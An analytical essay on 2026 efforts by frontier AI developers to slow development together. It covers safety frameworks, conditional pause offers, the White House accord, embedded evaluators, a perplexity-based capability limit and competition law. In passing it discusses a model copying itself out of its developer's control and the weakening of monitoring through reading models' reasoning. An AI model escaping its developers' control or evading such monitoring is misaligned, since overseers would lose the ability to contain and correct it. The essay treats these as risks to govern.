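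A safety commitment is best tested when it is hard to keep. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified safeguards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming system Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had paused part of its work and was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

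The pause is evidence that the promise had some effect, although OpenAI had also just suffered a serious security incident and might have paused for that reason alone. The rewriting is harder to interpret. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became this dangerous, so it didn't invent the plan under pressure. Still, rivals can't rely much on a rule that a developer is likely to rewrite as soon as it starts to bind.

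Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model raises a similar problem. In February 2026, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't qualify if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define, which is believable. But two of its three promises about rivals take effect only once a model meets the definition, so narrowing it also postpones them. Rosenstock illustrated this risk with the shrinking bushel, and it can arise without any intention to deceive.

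### What else could explain the record

The record is consistent with one company's example raising the standard and fear of rivals later lowering it, but also with several other explanations. Only a few companies matter here, they all watched the same events, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never published its first policy.

Similar frameworks may not be evidence of imitation. Many of the companies were responding to the same request at the Seoul summit, and METR had described what such a policy might contain before any company published one. OpenAI's footnotes show that it borrowed particular ideas, but not that it would have been less careful without them.

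Regulation may also have weakened voluntary promises by making them seem less necessary, a cause unrelated to rivals. GovAI says that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Regulation now influences the frameworks too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models covered by the European law, while OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The law may eventually maintain minimum standards that voluntary promises couldn't.

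Companies have also learned more about the risks. Under Anthropic's 2024 revision, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own became a reason for further tests instead of an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the levels of this ability it first considered didn't justify those safeguards. An outsider might see a change like this as a weakening of the standard even if the original was wrong.

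Companies have kept adding to their early frameworks, which is a good reason to doubt that those frameworks became a ceiling. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers containment during research and monitoring during internal use as well as protection after release. Most of this attention to internal use probably owes more to the incidents of 2026 than to any rival's framework. But a company that thought the early standard was enough wouldn't have gone further.

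The more demanding promise, to pause unconditionally, fared differently from the less demanding ones. In the median game, an early standard lasted because any player who departed from it alone lost money. A developer that drops its promise to pause loses some reputation but may gain months on its rivals, so there was little reason to expect the promise to last in the same way. This incentive doesn't establish that rivalry caused the change, but the companies say it was part of the reason.

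### Nobody has planned a joint response

The frameworks describe what each company will do on its own, mostly to prevent harm. Mengesha argues that they neglect what companies, governments and others should do together when prevention fails. He calls this the coordination gap.

One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself further. The developer may have a rule for a dangerous capability found in testing, but it probably has no agreed plan with cloud companies, rival developers and governments for finding the copies and shutting them down. They would have to discuss this for the first time during the crisis, without knowing how the others would react.

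Mengesha gives several reasons why companies don't prepare. The company that prepares bears the costs, while everybody shares the benefits. Vague plans also leave managers free to change course and give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. If a company sets its triggers too low, repeated false alarms will create pressure to relax them.

Mengesha also draws on an experiment about climate change by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when people didn't know exactly how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha thinks uncertainty about the threshold made each person less sure that the others would contribute. The comparison is worrying because AI developers know even less about where their danger lies, although they can investigate it, unlike people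 in a laboratory.

Older industries have partly solved this problem. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, which makes those outbreaks common knowledge early.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. A public authority would publish a list of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps or conflicts. To discourage empty promises, companies could put up money they would lose if they failed to act, or get easier access to government contracts if their plans were good.

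A registry could also help with conditional promises. If three developers each filed a plan to pause as long as the other two did, the authority could see that the plans were compatible and tell all three at once. Without the registry, each might keep waiting for evidence from the others. But the registry could also reveal that nobody intends to pause, and publishing that would make restraint less likely.

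Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and that an industry could gain too much influence over which emergencies appear on the list. He thinks an imperfect registry is better than waiting for a perfect one, and that it could begin with a few willing participants and regular drills. Even that would require rivals to share plans, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that people inside the companies worry that working together could get them into trouble under competition law. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

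## The attempts of 2026 to slow down together

Safety frameworks set out what each company would do alone. From June 2026, leading developers also said publicly that they might slow down together. By early December they had issued statements, paused some work, signed an accord at the White House and proposed common limits. The table sorts these signals by what they required developers to give up, whether they depended on others and whether outsiders could check them.

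| Date in 2026 | Signal | Cost to the sender | Conditional on others? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic says it expects to slow down if others do | Almost none | Yes | Nothing to check yet |
| July | Employees ask for ways to pace development | Little | They want joint action | The names are public |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to let evaluators work inside it | Staff time and some secrecy | No | Partly, through what evaluators publish |
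| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Lost development time | No | Not directly |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Audits and board time | Joint, but not enforceable | Partly, once auditors are in place |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes a measure of its models' progress | Rivals learn where it stands | No | Only with the models and test data |
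| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | No | Hardly |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait for new models | Up to two weeks per model | No | No |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits for all developers | None so far | The limits would be shared | No number to check yet |

### An offer and a letter

Anthropic made its June offer in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to Lawfare, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global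 AI development* (2026) reports the company's warning that if only one company stopped, rivals would race ahead.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and the June offer was a conditional replacement. Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, but a company in a stag hunt would want to keep it. Its weakness is that it applied only if every developer near the frontier also slowed down and this could be verified. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

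In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

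The letter probably did show researchers at rival companies that they shared the worry. Before July, a researcher at OpenAI might have suspected that people at Google felt the same way, and afterwards they could read each other's names on the letter. But knowing that others want the better outcome isn't enough to reach it, as the large groups in the weakest-link experiments found. The letter helps more with a different fear, that a rival company's leaders would want to race even if everyone else held back.

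### One Saturday in September

On the morning of 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times of the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

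Nobody specified how much AI development would slow. Amodei had proposed that companies let in embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. A company could promise only the first of these by itself that day, and Anthropic did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

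David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an election stunt.

OpenAI did pause some work that month. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, after an incident involving one of its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI made these sacrifices without depending on other developers to do the same. But like the August pause, they followed an accident, so they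 don't show that OpenAI would pause work when nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The model had presumably finished most of its training by then, so the release doesn't make the essay insincere, but a rival that judged Anthropic by its releases would have seen no slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic may have included that statement for legal reasons, but rivals can read it too.

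### Six signatures and some dates

The White House accord of 29 September was the first document that several leading developers signed together that year. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a single page with four layers of control:

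- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The accord could serve as a minimum standard for supervision, but it does not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

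For two months the accord had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced one. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held its first committee meeting.

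The dates are an improvement, because on 1 February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The minimum standards will be harder to judge, because they are internal and the companies write them. If companies learn of one another's first standards and just match them, undemanding standards set in January could last, as early results did in the median experiments. The regular meetings give the companies a chance to revise the standards together, which the students in those experiments didn't have.

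### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

Amodei's September proposal would give embedded evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they can watch safety work as it happens. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

METR's recent stay at Anthropic is an example of what this kind of access can produce. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and reported its findings on 5 November. METR estimated that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

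The report came out a week after the stay ended, much sooner than METR's earlier report on four companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a short delay like this makes it easier for rivals to hold back together. But rivals mainly learned from this report that Anthropic was speeding up, which could make them hurry.

Evaluators could avoid some of this by confirming that developers kept particular promises. For instance, METR could report that Anthropic had started no large training run before January, without revealing how good its latest model was. Rivals would learn that Anthropic had held back, but very little about how far ahead it was. The outside auditors that the accord requires could do the same, although none of its four layers gives them as much access as an employee has.

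### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

In the second part of his essay, Amodei argues for developing AI slowly enough to be safe, and describes what Anthropic has done towards that. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November to January for its next model, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as intended. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because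 American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

The loss is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because smaller research projects continue. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei expects these projects to make up for part of the delay, but by no means all. On the other hand, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

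Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security research. Amodei sees this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, since it gives people time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

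He wants Congress to go further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law covering developers at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and they publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an outside body it approves, tests and audits models and can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
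3. Developers give independent evaluators access close to that of an employee.
4. Developers wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. Models must meet safety and security standards that match their capabilities, and the regulator can stop the training or deployment of those that don't.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a fifth as long as the one it asks lawmakers to require. The shorter wait makes sense if the company fears falling behind when it waits alone.

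OpenAI published its statement a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes in full, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

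OpenAI also said that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is the same strategic uncertainty that undermined good outcomes in the laboratory experiments. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing, since it would also want its rivals to adopt stricter standards.

The two statements appeared on the same day and support each other in general terms. Anthropic's includes a delay, but OpenAI's does not include a matching one, and neither does the White House's account of the meeting three days later.

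### A delay that nobody outside can time

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, nobody will see pretraining start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Outsiders would have the same trouble verifying the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will check.

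One reason to believe the delay is real is that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. A company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so selling shares to the public can make its statements more believable.

Rivals may still learn little from it. Protecting its weights from theft is good for Anthropic whatever OpenAI does. And if Anthropic quietly started pretraining in December, OpenAI might not find out for months. An agreement that depended on the January date would need someone inside the company to confirm that the date was kept.

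Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Rivals could see that the model wasn't on general sale, but Anthropic explained what it had given up only months later, so the decision was a weaker public signal than it could have been.

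### Sincerity and share prices

Critics point out that these appeals have often coincided with Anthropic's fundraising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a share sale days before its June statement. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. The company's shares rose about 7% that morning, although a change in stock indexes was also forcing some funds to buy them.

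The coincidences are weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares and released several models during that time, so an essay published at almost any point would have appeared close to one event or the other. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

A selfish motive wouldn't make the promises to slow down meaningless, because in a stag hunt even a developer that cares only about profit would want to keep them if its rivals were careful. But both careful and careless companies would want to make an announcement that raises their share price, so rivals should pay more attention to the weeks of training a developer loses than to its essay about them.

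Anthropic says different things to different audiences, which is more troubling. A draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, the government could only ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. But in the November essay, Amodei wants a regulator that can block models, and a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling".

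Anthropic may have changed its mind, since one of its policy staff said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part about state rules. But rivals and lawmakers have reason to wait for the wording of a new bill before treating the November principles as Anthropic's position. The proposed law would also burden a company that has just raised $81 billion less than a smaller one trying to reach the frontier.

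### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that one careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". The company leads by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and market forces push the rest of the industry to follow. His main evidence comes from hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

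This mechanism would change the payoffs as well as the expectations. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a fast developer with a careful rival got 10, and 9 if both were careful. If it loses recruits and customers worth 3 by being the less careful company, it gets only 7, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the loss is worth less than 1, being fast is still the better choice. So the argument depends on how much recruits and customers care about carefulness, which Amodei does not measure.

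Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. His more serious objection is that Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to influence other companies, and that this speeds up everyone else. If even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, as he believes, the influence isn't worth the acceleration. Amodei acknowledges the tension. He thinks leading by example works best for the company in front, but says it still works to some extent from behind.

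The events of 2026 partly support the argument. OpenAI promised to match the embedded evaluators within hours, and six companies then agreed to outside auditors or evaluators. These practices were visible and fairly easy to copy. A long delay is neither visible nor easy to copy, and setting an example seems to have done less to encourage one. In the leadership experiments, too, most groups stayed at low effort even though one member had visibly gone first.

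Amodei doesn't think that example is enough. He says only a law can ensure widespread compliance, and he intends his voluntary steps to lead to one. A law would work even in a prisoner's dilemma, but Congress has to pass it first. In September, President Trump was pushing back against a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei's essay doesn't name a bill or sponsor for the proposed speed limit.

### A shared measure of capability

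Common limits need a common scale. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

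A lower figure means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of *L* means the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*^(−*L*).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
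| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major capabilities, which Pachocki can't predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI systems better. One such improvement would be a replacement for the current practice of reading models' written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he has not specified the first limit or a date.

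Microsoft soon followed with a figure of 0.819 for one of its own models. The two companies' scores are comparable because both used the same way of splitting text into tokens and the same test text, which OpenAI allowed Microsoft to use. Most developers split text differently, which alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00.

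Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. This would solve the problem with tokens, but the scores would still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and a developer that trains its models on different material might score worse without being behind.

More fundamentally, perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their scores. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2's score barely differs from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of the progress of the next three years.

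A limit would also encourage companies to look for improvements that the score doesn't capture. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which seems necessary. Pachocki thinks AI systems may soon discover much better ways to pretrain their successors, and the score could still help detect that kind of acceleration.

OpenAI says it hesitated to publish the figures because they show competitors where it stands. That risk makes the disclosure more believable than a statement of principle, although it could also push rivals to move faster. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. He adds that securities rules make it hard for Anthropic to do so until 14 December, so its silence in early December means little.

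### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. A joint delay could look like such an agreement, because customers would have to wait longer for better models. After Anthropic's June offer, Lawfare asked whether AI developers can legally agree to pause.

The legal risk probably depends on how developers slow down. A company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did, makes no agreement with anyone. A public offer to slow down if others do is closer to an agreement, because it invites rivals to respond. A signed promise not to go below a certain perplexity would plainly be an agreement between rivals. The law may therefore do most to discourage the steps that would give developers the most confidence in one another.

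Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. That is reasonable for evaluators, disclosures and pauses that each company decides on alone. It would be safer for a government to impose common limits. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would apply to each developer separately, so none would need an agreement with a competitor.

### Developers who haven't joined, and China

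Several important companies are missing from at least one list of signatories. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Google and Meta signed it, but they hadn't signed a call issued in Paris in November when that call was first reported. A missing signature doesn't prove that a company will refuse to cooperate, since Microsoft later published its perplexity score before most of the accord's signatories did. But even one company that refuses could undo the others' restraint.

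Chinese developers are the hardest to bring into a joint slowdown. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because if they slowed more, those projects would overtake them.

Repeated waits could quickly use up such a lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and have to wait 75 days before using each new model to build the next. If each wait delayed them by the full 75 days and Chinese developers didn't wait, the lead would disappear during the third wait. The real loss would be smaller, because other research would continue. Amodei also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he wants export controls on chips to protect the lead in the meantime.

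ABC News reports that he ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help each learn of the other's accidents but wouldn't slow AI development in either country.
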